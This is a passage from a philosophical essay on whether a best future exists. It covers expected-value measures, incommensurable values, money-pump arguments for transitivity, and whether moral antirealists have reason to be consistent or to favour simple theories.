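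Even a ranking without gaps or loops can lack a best future if the improvements never end. Suppose that adding one more happy person would always make a future better. Then for every future, there is a better one. Physical limits may end this series, since Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of galaxies that humanity could ever affect at 20 billion. But they also list infinite value among the things that future generations might miss out on, so we can't assume there is a best future.

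### A measure

A ranking of futures is not enough to compare gambles between them. Suppose Nadia numbers four futures 0, 2, 4 and 5, from worst to best. A 50–50 gamble between the middle two averages 3, and a 50–50 gamble between the outer two averages 2.5. But the numbers 0, 2, 4 and 10 give the same ranking, and with them the outer gamble averages 5, which is higher than the middle gamble's 3.

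The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem in the 1940s by using preferences between gambles to fix the distances. Let (*p*X, (1 − *p*)Z) be a gamble that leads to X with probability *p* and otherwise to Z. They needed two more conditions:

- Continuity: if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then there is some probability *p* for which Y ∼ (*p*X, (1 − *p*)Z). Some gamble between the better and the worse future is exactly as good as the one in between.
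- Independence: for any Z and any *p* above 0, X ≽ Y if and only if (*p*X, (1 − *p*)Z) ≽ (*p*Y, (1 − *p*)Z). Mixing the same chance of a third future into both options doesn't change which is better.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that a ranking of gambles satisfies all four conditions if and only if there is a value function *v* that represents it by expected value, meaning that one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected value is at least as high. The expected value of (*p*X, (1 − *p*)Z) is *p* × *v*(X) + (1 − *p*) × *v*(Z).

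Let E be extinction and T a best feasible future, and set *v*(E) = 0 and *v*(T) = 1. Suppose Nadia can choose between a guarantee of some pleasant future F and a gamble between T and E. If the chance of T is low, she prefers the guarantee, and if it is high enough, she prefers the gamble. Suppose she is indifferent when T has an 80% chance and E has a 20% chance. Then *v*(F) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

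The same method works for more complicated gambles. Suppose Nadia values another future, G, at 0.3, and faces a 50–50 gamble between F and G. By independence, she can replace F and G with the gambles she finds equally good, which have an 80% and a 30% chance of T respectively. She now has a 55% chance of T and a 45% chance of extinction, so she values the whole gamble at 0.55. The theorem's proof relies on this kind of substitution.

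The function *v* is unique only "up to positive affine transformation", which means that one can multiply every value by the same positive number and add the same number to every value without changing the ranking of any gamble. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one such transformation, which multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32. If Nadia multiplies her values by 4 and adds 1, extinction gets 1, T gets 5 and F gets 4.2. F still lies four-fifths of the way from extinction to T, but its value is now 84% of T's instead of 80%. So "80% of the value" has no meaning until someone chooses a zero point.

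The percentages in *Better Futures* therefore measure distance from extinction, and they only make sense if T is better than extinction. Someone who thinks that any future with suffering is worse than an empty universe may deny that it is. She can still have a value function, but she can't use this scale.

The four conditions also put very little limit on what the values are. To illustrate how far apart moral views can be, Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that one view gives their common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 and another gives it 0.8. Nadia and Omar could disagree by this much and both satisfy every condition. (The theorem also gives no way to compare a unit on her scale with a unit on his.)

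Some people's preferences break the conditions on gambles. For example, someone who would refuse even a tiny chance of extinction in exchange for an improvement violates continuity. But she may not really mean it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people say they wouldn't risk death for $10, yet they would cross a street to pick up a dropped $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

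Violations of independence are harder to explain away. The economist Maurice Allais described a well-known case with sums of money, and it also works with futures. Suppose Nadia can choose between a good future for certain and a gamble with a 66% chance of the same good future, a 33% chance of a slightly better one and a 1% chance of extinction. She chooses the certain good future. Now suppose extinction is likely whatever she does, and she can choose between a 34% chance of the good future and a 33% chance of the slightly better one. She may well choose the 33% chance, since the extra 1% risk of extinction hardly seems to matter any more.

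The two choices differ only in what happens in the other 66% of cases, and within each choice, both options give the same outcome in those cases. By independence, that shared outcome shouldn't affect her choice. No value function can represent both of her preferences by expected value, though many people find them reasonable. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that accommodates them by weakening independence and adding a function for how willing a person is to accept a risk of something bad for a chance of something good.

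Nadia can have a best future without a measure of value, since she can break independence and still have a complete and transitive ranking of the futures. But she needs a measure to distinguish two kinds of endless improvement. Suppose the futures have values of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Whichever one she settles for, another is worth twice as much. Now suppose each further century of effort halves the remaining shortfall, so that the values are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on, approaching 1 but never reaching it. There is still no best future, but if she settles for the fourth, she loses at most a sixteenth of the value that any future could have. Both series have the same order, so only with the measure can she tell that the lack of a best future is a serious problem in the first and a trivial one in the second.

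### How the percentile definition helps

A best feasible future only has to reach the 99.99th percentile, so there can be one even if there is no absolute best. The percentile comes from a probability distribution over all the futures that might come about. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this distribution "pseudo-objective", meaning that it is the estimate of someone much better informed than Nadia or anyone else is now, but who still can't predict the results of chaotic processes. It concerns how likely the futures are, not how good they are, so an antirealist can use it as easily as a realist.

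Suppose each future in an endless series is better than the one before, and the first has a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. The chance of getting one of the first thirteen is 99.988%, and the chance of getting one of the first fourteen is 99.994%. So the fourteenth future is at the 99.99th percentile and counts as a best feasible future, even though infinitely many are better.

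The definition gives Nadia a target by ignoring the most extreme possibilities. Suppose the futures in this series have values of 1, 2, 3 and so on, with extinction at 0. On the new scale, the fourteenth has a value of 1, the twenty-eighth has a value of 2, and the seventh just qualifies as mostly great. If the values grew much faster, the futures beyond the cut-off could be so good that a "best feasible" future had only a tiny fraction of their value. This may not matter much to someone who wants to steer towards good futures, as long as the better ones are too unlikely to aim at.

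### Why a ranking might have gaps

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only complete rankings, and they admit in a note that completeness is "a very substantive assumption". The most influential argument against it is the small improvement argument. Suppose Nadia thinks that neither Garden nor Voyage is better. Garden+ is just like Garden except that one more species of songbird survives, which makes it better than Garden. If Garden and Voyage were equally good, Garden+ would also have to be better than Voyage. But one more songbird species doesn't seem enough to decide between such different futures. So Garden and Voyage are not equally good, and neither is better.

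Philosophers call such pairs incommensurable but disagree about what explains them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes several explanations, and each has a different consequence for the search for the best future.

Perhaps one future is better, or the two are exactly equal, and Nadia just doesn't know enough to tell which. Then there is a best future that she can't identify. Some philosophers go further and argue that, because of how comparatives work in language, one of any two things must always be at least as tall, as red or as good as the other.

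Broome thinks the explanation is vagueness. Some colours are definitely redder than a given reddish orange, some are definitely not, and others are borderline. Similarly, one can imagine a series of versions of Voyage, each better than the last. The early ones are definitely worse than Garden, the late ones definitely better, and those in between are borderline. Every way of making "better" precise gives a complete ranking, so there is always a best future, but it can be indeterminate which one it is.

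Broome once defended this view with the collapsing principle. Suppose Garden is definitely not better than Voyage, but it is not definite that Voyage isn't better than Garden. According to the principle, Voyage is then definitely better. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Broome accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers large countries for his holidays and doesn't care about size beyond that. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which would require France to be definitely large. But it also implies that China is definitely better than France, which would require France to be definitely not large. Broome still prefers vagueness as an explanation, partly because hard comparisons seem to come in degrees. As Voyage improves through the borderline zone,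 the case for calling it better gets steadily stronger.

The philosopher Ruth Chang proposes a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and this would not change if Mozart were slightly better. But she thinks they are comparable. Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, and a long series of small improvements could turn that sculptor into Michelangelo's equal. Chang thinks no single small improvement could make a comparable pair incomparable, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

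Rabinowicz (2009), in *Values Compared*, is not convinced by Chang's argument, which reminds him of the puzzle about a heap of sand, where no single grain seems to decide whether there is a heap. If "comparable" is vague, the series could begin with a comparable pair and end with an incomparable one without any sharp break.

Chang thinks a choice is justified only if some positive relation holds between the options, so it matters to her whether Garden and Voyage are on a par or incomparable. Nadia can justifiably choose either if they are on a par, but neither if they are incomparable. On Sen's view, she can choose either in both cases, because neither is worse than the other. But she has to be careful over time. If she gives up Garden+ for Voyage, and later gives up Voyage for plain Garden, she ends up with less than she started with, even though she never chose something worse than what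 she had.

### When everyone's ranking is complete but betterness isn't

Rabinowicz doubts Chang's argument for parity but thinks the idea makes sense, and he explains it in terms of preferences. One future is better than another if rationality requires everyone to prefer it. Two futures are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one.

To make this precise, he considers the whole set of permissible preference orderings. X is better than Y if X comes above Y in every one of them. Add Voyage+, a slightly improved Voyage, and suppose that there are exactly three permissible orderings, with the best futures at the top:

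| Ordering 1 | Ordering 2 | Ordering 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Garden+ | Voyage+ | Garden+ and Voyage+ (tied) |
| Garden | Voyage | Garden and Voyage (tied) |
| Voyage+ | Garden+ | |
| Voyage | Garden | |

All three orderings put Garden+ above Garden and Voyage+ above Voyage, and these are the only rankings they share. So Garden+ is better than Garden, Voyage+ is better than Voyage, and no other future in the table is better than any other. Garden+ and Voyage+ are on a par at the top, so there is no best future. But each ordering on its own is complete and has a top.

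If there are objective facts about which preferences are rational, a realist can accept this account, and then she has no single best future to search for. A subjectivist whose preferences match the first ordering does have one, Garden+. In this case, there is no single best future only if the ranking must not depend on whose preferences we use.

### Percentiles with gaps

The percentile definition depends on the share of futures that a given future is at least as good as, so gaps in a person's preferences can leave no future that meets it. Suppose that half the probability falls on futures like Garden and half on futures like Voyage. Nadia can rank the gardens among themselves and the voyages among themselves, but she can't compare any garden with any voyage. Even the best garden or voyage is then at least as good as only 50% of futures, so no future reaches the 99.99th percentile and none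 is a best feasible future.

Statisticians face a similar problem when they compare, say, diets rich in different nutrients. *On Multivariate Quantiles Under Partial Orders* (Belloni and Winkler, 2011) solves it by ranking each item only among those comparable with it. An item's percentile is the probability that a random item comparable with it is no better. By this measure, the top 0.01% of gardens and the top 0.01% of voyages all count as best feasible futures, so Nadia has two targets.

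Taken alone, this measure automatically gives a perfect score to any bizarre future that is comparable with nothing but itself. To deal with such cases, Belloni and Winkler also record what share of the whole each item is comparable with. At each percentile, they select the items comparable with the largest share, which would exclude the bizarre future. They warn that when comparability is low, their percentiles mean something quite different from ordinary ones. For example, a future at the 99.99th percentile among gardens is not better than 99.99% of all possible futures.

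Nadia's gaps are probably less extreme than this, because she would prefer an excellent garden to a dismal voyage. We can represent partial indecision with two value functions, both with extinction at 0. One future is better than another only if it does at least as well on both functions and better on at least one. Suppose the first function gives Garden 1 and Voyage 0.4, while the second gives Garden 0.4 and Voyage 1. If a mostly-great future must have at least half the value on both, neither of Nadia's favourites qualifies, though a compromise worth 0.7 on each does. If half the value on either function is enough, all three qualify. So someone with gaps can still use the definition, but she has to decide how to apply it, and her decision affects how many futures count as mostly great.

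### Are gaps likelier without moral facts?

Simple subjectivists have a good reason to expect gaps. Nobody has thought about more than a handful of distant futures, so Nadia has no preference between most pairs of them, and on this view only her preferences could make one future better than another relative to her. A realist can say that either Garden or Voyage is better and nobody has found out which, but a simple subjectivist can say this only if Nadia already has a preference that she hasn't noticed.

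One reply is that preferences are just dispositions to choose. If Nadia had to choose between Garden and Voyage, she would choose one, so her ranking would be complete. But Rabinowicz argues that not every choice comes from the kind of disposition that counts as a preference. Someone who sees strong reasons on both sides and can't weigh them may pick one because she has to, without resolving the conflict. It would be strange to conclude that the future she picked was better, even relative to her.

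A better reply is that a subjectivist can fill gaps that a realist can't. If Nadia comes to prefer Garden, then Garden becomes better relative to her, without her making a mistake. A realist who thinks that Garden and Voyage are on a par can commit herself to Garden, and Chang thinks this can give her a reason to pursue it, but the two futures will still be on a par. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists don't think rationality requires complete preferences anyway. They require only that a person could complete her preferences without breaking the other conditions, such as transitivity.

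The number of gaps probably depends more on how many things matter than on whether there are moral facts. A realist who thinks that only total happiness matters, and that happiness has a precise measure, can compare any two futures, and so can a subjectivist who cares only about total happiness. A realist who thinks that freedom, knowledge, beauty and happiness all matter has the same trouble comparing Garden and Voyage as Nadia does. Derek Parfit, who believed in objective values, thought that some comparisons are imprecise, and that this imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

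Gaps are therefore more likely if betterness depends on the half-formed preferences that people now have, but discovering moral facts wouldn't necessarily remove these gaps. Moral facts might not guarantee the other conditions either. Even if there are objective values, value could have no upper limit, and then there might be no best future. A realist may believe that no benefit could make up for a chance of some terrible wrong, and this ranking violates continuity. On Rabinowicz's account, betterness is transitive only because the permissible preferences are, and he admits that this makes its transitivity less secure than one might wish.

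A subjectivist, on the other hand, may satisfy every condition on the list. Suppose all Omar wants from the distant future is as much happiness as possible, he judges gambles by their expected happiness, and only finitely many futures are within reach. His preferences are then complete and transitive, and satisfy continuity and independence. Relative to him, there is a best future, or a tie for best, and if the best is better than extinction, every other future has an exact percentage of its value. He may still have no idea which future contains the most happiness, and so no idea which is best.

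## Why be consistent if there are no moral facts?

If Nadia's preferences run in a circle, a moral realist can tell her that she has made a mistake. Facts can't contradict one another, and most realists think that facts about what is better can't go in circles either, so at least one of her judgements must be false. An antirealist can't say this. If there are no facts for Nadia's preferences to match, it's unclear why they have to be consistent, and she may see no reason to change them.

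Shrugging could leave Nadia without a best future to aim at. It would also undermine the usual way of searching for one, since philosophers compare distant futures largely by finding conflicts between plausible judgements and giving up some of those judgements. In *Why Should Ethical Anti-Realists Do Ethics?* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith likens this to drawing a curve through data points. A scientist may prefer a smooth curve that misses a few points because she thinks it is more likely to be true. If there is no truth about which futures are better, Nadia could draw a jagged curve through all her intuitions, or draw no curve at all.

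Carlsmith has realist friends who say they would stop caring about consistency if they became antirealists. Some antirealists have the same impulse. The writer Scott Alexander, reviewing an earlier book by MacAskill, imagined a philosopher jumping out of the bushes like a mugger, armed with a proof, and said he wasn't sure he wanted to play the philosophy game. (He later conceded that he had been doing philosophy like everyone else.)

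### Three worlds in a circle

Alexander was reacting to a puzzle about population. Carlsmith's version, which he adapts from the philosopher Michael Huemer, has three worlds. World A, which has nothing to do with Nadia's future A, is a small utopia. World A+ makes everyone in the utopia slightly happier and adds, in some distant part of the galaxy, a vast number of lizards whose lives are just worth living. In World Z, everyone has a life slightly better than the lizards had in A+. The numbers might be:

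| World | Inhabitants and their welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 99 | 9,900 | 99 |
| A+ | the same 100 people at 100, and a million lizards at 1 | 1,010,000 | about 1.01 |
| Z | the same people and lizards, all at 2 | 2,000,200 | 2 |

A+ seems better than A, because it is better for everyone in A and the extra lives are worth living. Z seems better than A+, because it has the same individuals, higher total and average wellbeing, and no inequality. But A seems much better than Z. Anyone who accepts the first two judgements and transitivity must conclude that Z is better than A. With enough lizards, the same argument works against any finite utopia. Parfit called this result the repugnant conclusion.

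Suppose that Nadia makes all three judgements and, as an antirealist, sees no reason to give any of them up.

### Contradictions and circles

Some inconsistencies are impossible to have or to act on, whatever one thinks about moral facts. Nadia can't both prefer A to Z and not prefer A to Z. As Carlsmith points out, someone who has decided to buy a suit and also decided not to buy it won't do both.

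Contradictions can be harder to spot in general principles. A person might resolve to blame anyone who lets a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, never to blame anyone who buys such a suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and to treat the two cases alike. Each resolution is appealing, but no one could carry out all three. People sometimes respond to this kind of problem by saying that they don't care much about consistency, but that doesn't let them keep all their resolutions, because no one can have a contradictory policy.

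Nadia, by contrast, can carry out her circular policy. She can choose A+ over A, Z over A+ and A over Z whenever she faces one of those pairs, and pick one of the three when all are on offer. The antirealist therefore needs another reason for her to change the policy.

### A taste for consistency

Antirealists often trace reasons back to what a person wants, so they might say that Nadia simply wants her preferences to be transitive. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, writes that he cares about resolving the inconsistencies he finds in himself.

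Carlsmith has two objections. If transitivity is just one of the things Nadia cares about, she should weigh it against the others, and she may not want it enough to swap a utopia for a world of lizards. Philosophers, however, treat it as a condition that every acceptable view must meet. Carlsmith also doubts that a liking for tidy preferences could explain why ethics matters to people. Next to suffering, death and oppression, such a liking seems too "dry and thin" to matter much.

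Someone could accept the first unwelcome implication and treat transitivity as one value among many. This position is coherent, but it gives Nadia no reason to change if she doesn't share that value.

### Money pumps

Another answer is that circular preferences can cost a person money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes an academic in 1955 choosing among three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers full to associate because it is more prestigious for only slightly less money, and associate to assistant for the same reason. But she prefers assistant to full because the difference in pay is now large enough to outweigh prestige.

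She starts with the full professorship and pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap it for the assistant professorship. She pays another $20 to swap that for the associate professorship, and a third $20 to get the full professorship back. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

This only works if she doesn't know all the offers in advance. If she does, she can reason backwards from the last one. She would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would lead her back to the full professorship with less money. She prefers the assistant professorship to that, so she would refuse the second swap. She would therefore make only the first swap and end up with the assistant professorship, which she prefers to the full one.

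Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, close this escape by changing the offers. She again starts with the full professorship, and the bargaining ends as soon as she accepts something:

1. She can pay $20 to keep the full professorship.
2. If she refuses, she can swap it for the associate professorship for free.
3. If she refuses that too, she can swap it for the assistant professorship for free.

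At the third offer, she would take the assistant professorship. So at the second, she is really choosing between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. At the first, then, she is really choosing between associate and a full professorship that costs her $20. If she prefers full to associate by more than $20, she pays, even though she knows she could have kept the full professorship for free.

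Rabinowicz had earlier designed another money pump that works on people with foresight, but it worked only if they would keep trusting their own rationality even after doing something irrational. The new pump doesn't need this assumption because accepting is the rational choice at each stage and ends the bargaining.

The sums can also be much larger. Suppose she would always pay one cent more for the option she prefers, however much the options already cost. The dean can then prepare about a hundred million offers, each one cent cheaper than the last. The first lets her keep her full professorship for $1,000,000.02. By the same backward reasoning, she accepts it.

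Nadia is in the same position, with World A as the full professorship, Z as the associate professorship and A+ as the assistant one. Someone who could offer her these worlds could charge her for keeping A.

### Sticking to a plan

The academic could decide at the start to refuse every offer and then stick to that plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson considers six versions of it and rejects them all. At the third offer, the academic would rather be an assistant professor than a full one, so if she sticks to the plan, she chooses what she likes less. If making the plan changes her preferences, she has escaped by giving up her circular preferences, which supports the view that something was wrong with them.

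She might instead care about sticking to her plans for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this would be irrational, because by the third offer her reasons for making the plan no longer apply. He thinks it is also irrational to care about avoiding a money pump for its own sake, because what she could have had earlier is a sunk cost. Carlsmith doesn't accept that it is irrational to keep a commitment against one's later preferences.

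An antirealist may have trouble using Gustafsson's reply. Gustafsson acknowledges that it departs from purely formal decision theory, because it restricts what a rational person may care about. If no facts determine what is worth caring about, it is hard to see why it would be irrational for Nadia to care about keeping her plans.

A similar difficulty arises over what counts as the same outcome. Carlsmith describes a case he heard from the philosopher Johann Frick. A woman prefers having a moderately happy child to having none, and prefers having none to having a very happy child who needs an expensive operation. But once she has a moderately happy child who could have the operation, she would be obliged to pay for it, so she prefers to pay. As her information changes, she might pay to conceive, then pay for the operation, and finally, on learning that she isn't pregnant yet, pay to avoid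 conceiving. She would have paid three times to end up where she started, but she doesn't seem irrational.

Her preferences aren't circular if having a child and neglecting an obligation is a different outcome from having a child when no operation exists. But if we can redescribe outcomes whenever we like, nobody's preferences are ever circular. Gustafsson's rule is to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires people to be indifferent between them. This rule also depends on a view about what it is rational to care about.

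### Are facts about rationality any less strange?

Gustafsson argues that circular preferences are irrational, not that they are likely to cost anyone money. On his view, rationality forbids knowingly paying for what one could have kept for free. He adds that if preferences would force a person to break a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, including ones where nobody is trying to exploit her.

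Many people who deny moral facts treat requirements like these as binding. They may think there is no fact about whether Nadia should help strangers, yet say that she should follow the laws of probability and do whatever best satisfies her preferences. It's hard to hold both views. A fact that everyone ought to have transitive preferences, whatever they wanted, would be strange in the same way that Mackie thought objective values were. "Do what you want" has the same problem, because it is also a claim about what a person should do, and it isn't true if there are no facts of that kind.

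Antirealists can reply that "you should follow the laws of probability" may mean only that people who do so tend to end up with more accurate beliefs. That claim is about cause and effect, so an antirealist can accept it, though it matters only to people who want accurate beliefs. The equivalent claim about transitivity would be that people with circular preferences risk paying for nothing. Nadia can agree with this and still ask how big the risk is.

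### What it costs to break a circle

The risk is probably small, since few people meet anyone like the dean. Carlsmith imagines an antirealist who estimates how much money she will lose through her circular preferences, compares this with what she could gain from jogging or practising public speaking, and decides that resolving her preferences about the lizards is less urgent.

Defenders of money-pump arguments may say that coherence is different because it requires no sacrifice. Nadia can avoid losing money for nothing just by not trading in circles. Carlsmith replies that wherever she stops, she acts against one of her preferences. If she keeps World A, she acts against her preference for A+ over A; if she stops at A+, against her preference for Z over A+; and if she stops at Z, against her preference for A over Z. Each preference reflects something she cares about, and she may care about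 all three more than about the money.

He also finds it odd to offer Nadia an incentive to become coherent. Incentives make sense for someone who already has a settled goal, but she is still deciding which goal to have. She could become any of several coherent people, who disagree about whether A or Z is the best of the three worlds. All of them would like the extra money, so the prospect of saving it doesn't help her choose between them.

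These objections work well against the claim that everyone should be coherent because it pays, but they are less reassuring for someone who wants to steer towards the best future. Even if nobody exploits her, she can't tell which of the three worlds to aim for, and this is a much bigger problem for her than losing $20.

### Four fruits

Another argument for transitivity doesn't depend on anyone losing money. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. Carlsmith asks which of these lotteries she should prefer:

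- Lottery I: a 50% chance of an apple and a 50% chance of a pear.
- Lottery II: a 50% chance of an orange and a 50% chance of grapes.

An apple is better than an orange, and a pear is better than grapes, so Lottery I seems better. But grapes are better than an apple, and an orange is better than a pear, so Lottery II seems better too. She can't prefer each lottery to the other, so her preferences are now contradictory as well as circular.

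The argument relies on stochastic dominance, a principle Carlsmith at first stated too loosely. He wrote that one lottery is better than another if, for every outcome of the other, it offers something better with at least the same probability. Suppose one lottery gives an even chance of 0 and 1 in value, and a second gives an even chance of 2 and −100. The 2 is better than both the 0 and the 1 and as probable as each, so the second lottery would count as better despite the even chance of −100. Carlsmith has since added a note saying that this wasn't the principle he had in mind.

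The mistake is to count the 2 twice. For lotteries like these, we can divide each lottery into equally likely outcomes and match every outcome of the first with a different outcome of the second. Under the principle, the first lottery is better if each of its outcomes is better than its match. The −100 then has to match either the 0 or the 1, and it is worse than both. The argument about fruit still works, because it uses each fruit only once in each comparison.

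The principle gives an even stranger result for Nadia's three worlds. Suppose a lottery gives each world a one-third chance, and we compare two copies of it by matching A in the first with Z in the second, Z with A+, and A+ with A. Nadia thinks each world in the first copy is better than its match in the second, so the principle implies that the lottery is better than itself.

Nadia can avoid these contradictions by rejecting stochastic dominance, and no moral fact rules that out. But the principle seems at least as obvious as any of her judgements about the lizards. She would also need another way to compare gambles before she could do much else, because someone who tries to influence the distant future is nearly always choosing between gambles.

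### Seeing oneself whole

In a second essay, *Seeing More Whole*, Carlsmith tries to explain why an antirealist might do ethics without needing a bribe or a liking for order. Part of his answer is that doing ethics shows people what they can and can't be. Suppose Nadia says on Monday that she prefers A+ to A, on Tuesday that she prefers Z to A+, and on Wednesday that she prefers A to Z. On Thursday she denies that her preferences go in a circle. Each answer sounds sensible, but the four can't all be true. Nadia has made an ordinary mistake about herself, and would have made it even if there were no moral facts.

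Carlsmith found it helpful to stop asking which judgement to drop and instead notice that he couldn't have everything he wanted. Afterwards, none of the principles behind the puzzle seemed obvious to him, and the one that favours Z over A+ appealed to him less than before.

This argument gives Nadia a reason to admit that her preferences are circular, but not necessarily a reason to change them. If she changes her answer on Thursday and admits that they are circular, she is no longer mistaken about anything.

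Doing ethics can also show people what they are like. A man who declares that all men are equal but owns slaves has a false picture of himself, and we can show him this without proving that slavery is wrong. Carlsmith thinks that people who give up on general principles and say only that their values are complicated lose some of this self-knowledge. Someone who wants to maximise total happiness at least knows what he is working for, whatever is wrong with that goal.

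The last part of the account is about choice. In one example, a woman eating pork hears about a man who keeps his dog in a cramped crate and beats it. She is horrified, but when she remembers that farms treat pigs in much the same way, she feels nothing. She wonders whether soft fur explains the difference, but finds that she would also mind if the animal were a hippo. She eventually realises that she sympathises with whichever animals her culture taught her to care about.

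A realist might say that this pattern is arbitrary and that her indifference to the pig is a bias. An antirealist can't just assume this, because all her reactions have causes, including her sympathy for the dog. But now that she sees the pattern, she can ask whether she wants to keep living by it. She may think again about what upset her about the dog, decide that it was the suffering, and stop eating the pig. Carlsmith thinks that what she values depends partly on what she then chooses. If the pig's suffering leads her to stop, she cares about it, even if she still feels little.

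Carlsmith admits that his account, like the other two, leaves open how much this is worth. He says it is worth a lot to him but still competes with everything else a person might do. Even so, I think his account suits people searching for the best future better than the other two do, because these people hope to affect far more lives than their own. It would be odd for Nadia to work hard to steer the future without caring whether she knew what she was steering towards. But someone who doesn't want to understand herself in this way can still be indifferent to this argument.

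### Simple theories

Many philosophers want more than transitive rankings. They look for a few deep principles that explain all our moral judgements, and are willing to reject many of those judgements to get them. In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Michael Zhao calls this radical moral theorising and argues that it is easier to justify if there are moral truths.

Zhao's argument begins with two students who hand in identical essays. They might have written them separately, but it is much more likely that they worked together. A single explanation that makes the evidence likely is better than two separate explanations that make it a coincidence. Zhao thinks the same reasoning can apply to ethics. Suppose there are ten kinds of act, such as injuring people and breaking promises, and each could be either wrong or permissible. If there are ten unrelated duties to discover, there are 2¹⁰,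 or 1,024, possible patterns, but if a single feature makes acts wrong and there are twenty candidates for that feature, there are at most twenty.

Suppose also that, on each hypothesis, all the patterns are equally likely, and that one of the twenty matches what we observe. The observed pattern is then about fifty times as likely on the single-feature hypothesis as on the hypothesis of unrelated duties. Unless we started out thinking that unrelated duties were more than fifty times as probable, we should now favour the simpler theory. We may even be right to favour it when it conflicts with some of our judgements, if those judgements are fallible enough.

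The argument that a simpler moral theory is more likely to be true works only if there are moral truths. Even then, it doesn't always favour simplicity. W. D. Ross, a realist, had great confidence in ordinary moral judgements and accepted several basic duties. Huemer trusts such judgements less and is willing to revise more of them.

Zhao considers several other reasons that an antirealist might give for wanting a simple theory:

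- It might be easier to use. But people usually make everyday moral judgements quickly and without effort, while a utilitarian may have to estimate the effects of many possible acts.
- It might avoid arbitrary distinctions, such as a slaveholder's distinction by skin colour. But most people accept some distinctions that they can't explain, such as the one between doing harm and allowing it, and every theory has to stop explaining somewhere.
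- Someone might just like simple theories. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, for example, wanted general principles because he wished to be "whole and interconnected". But Zhao thinks it would be too self-assertive to condemn other people on the basis of a preference they don't share.

He concludes that if there are no moral truths, philosophers can still tidy up particular areas of morality but probably shouldn't replace most of it.

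Like Sayre-McCord, Zhao counts subjectivists as realists, so his conclusion applies only to error theorists and expressivists. Still, I doubt that his argument gives subjectivists much support for simple theories. For a subjectivist, a theory has to match the facts about somebody's preferences. Human preferences have many unrelated causes, so Nadia has little reason to expect hers to follow from one principle.

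A realist might accept the repugnant conclusion because the theory that implies it is simple and explains a great deal. An error theorist or expressivist can't treat simplicity as evidence for a moral theory, so unless she values simplicity for another reason, her dislike of the conclusion may be reason enough to reject the theory. Antirealists may therefore end up with less surprising views about which futures are best.

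Carlsmith's account offers a possible reply, since wanting to know what one is working for is more than a preference for neatness. But Zhao's worry about imposing one's preferences on others still applies, because someone who steers the future chooses for everyone who will live in it.

### What consistency leaves open

Suppose Nadia decides to break her circle after all. She could deny that A+ is better than A, and say that adding lives barely worth living can make a world worse. She might then have to admit that creating a few miserable lives could be better than creating a great many barely happy ones. She could deny that Z is better than A+, and say that no number of tiny gains for lizards makes up for the loss of a utopia. Or she could accept that Z is better than A. Transitivity requires her to give up at least one of the three judgements but doesn't determine which, so she could end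 up aiming for a small utopia or a galaxy full of lizards.

Consistent preferences can also be much stranger than any of these. Parfit imagined a man with Future Tuesday Indifference. The man cares about his future pain as other people do, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day, and that Tuesdays aren't special. His preferences can still be complete and transitive. Parfit thought they were plainly irrational, and that theories which base all reasons on a person's desires can't explain why.

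Sharon Street, a constructivist, defends the opposite view in a paper on Parfit's example. She calls people like the man in that example "ideally coherent eccentrics". Others include a man who wants above all to count blades of grass, and a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose strongest desire is to make others suffer. She accepts that these people aren't making a mistake if their values are coherent and they have the facts right. She argues that this seems less absurd once we imagine them in detail. A man who was fully consistent in his indifference to Tuesdays would be so unlike anyone we have met that we shouldn't trust our first reaction to him very much.

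Street can still oppose Caligula and want others to stop him, but she can't show him that his own values commit him to something better. If he ranks possible futures by how much suffering they contain, with more always better, his ranking can meet every condition for having a best future, and he can search for it as carefully as Nadia does.

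## Can idealised preferences set the standard?

Nadia and Caligula can search for their best futures only if they might be wrong about which futures those are. Simple subjectivism allows only a few kinds of mistake. Nadia can be wrong about the facts, as Omar may be about which future contains the most happiness. She can also be wrong about what she cares about, for instance by thinking she cares about freedom when she mostly cares about impressing her friends. But once she has the facts right and knows what she cares about, she has nothing left to find out about which future is her best.

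Idealising subjectivists leave more room for Nadia to be mistaken, because they use the preferences of an improved version of her. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) roughly defines the view as holding that something is valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealising procedure. A realist could accept this definition without the "because". He might think that a fully informed Nadia would favour the best future because she would have learned that it was best, whereas the subjectivist thinks it is best because she would favour it.

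MacAskill's translation claim depends on this view. If ideal reflection would give Nadia no definite preferences, or could give her several conflicting sets, her translated sentences about the best future don't refer to anything in particular.

### Who is idealised, and how

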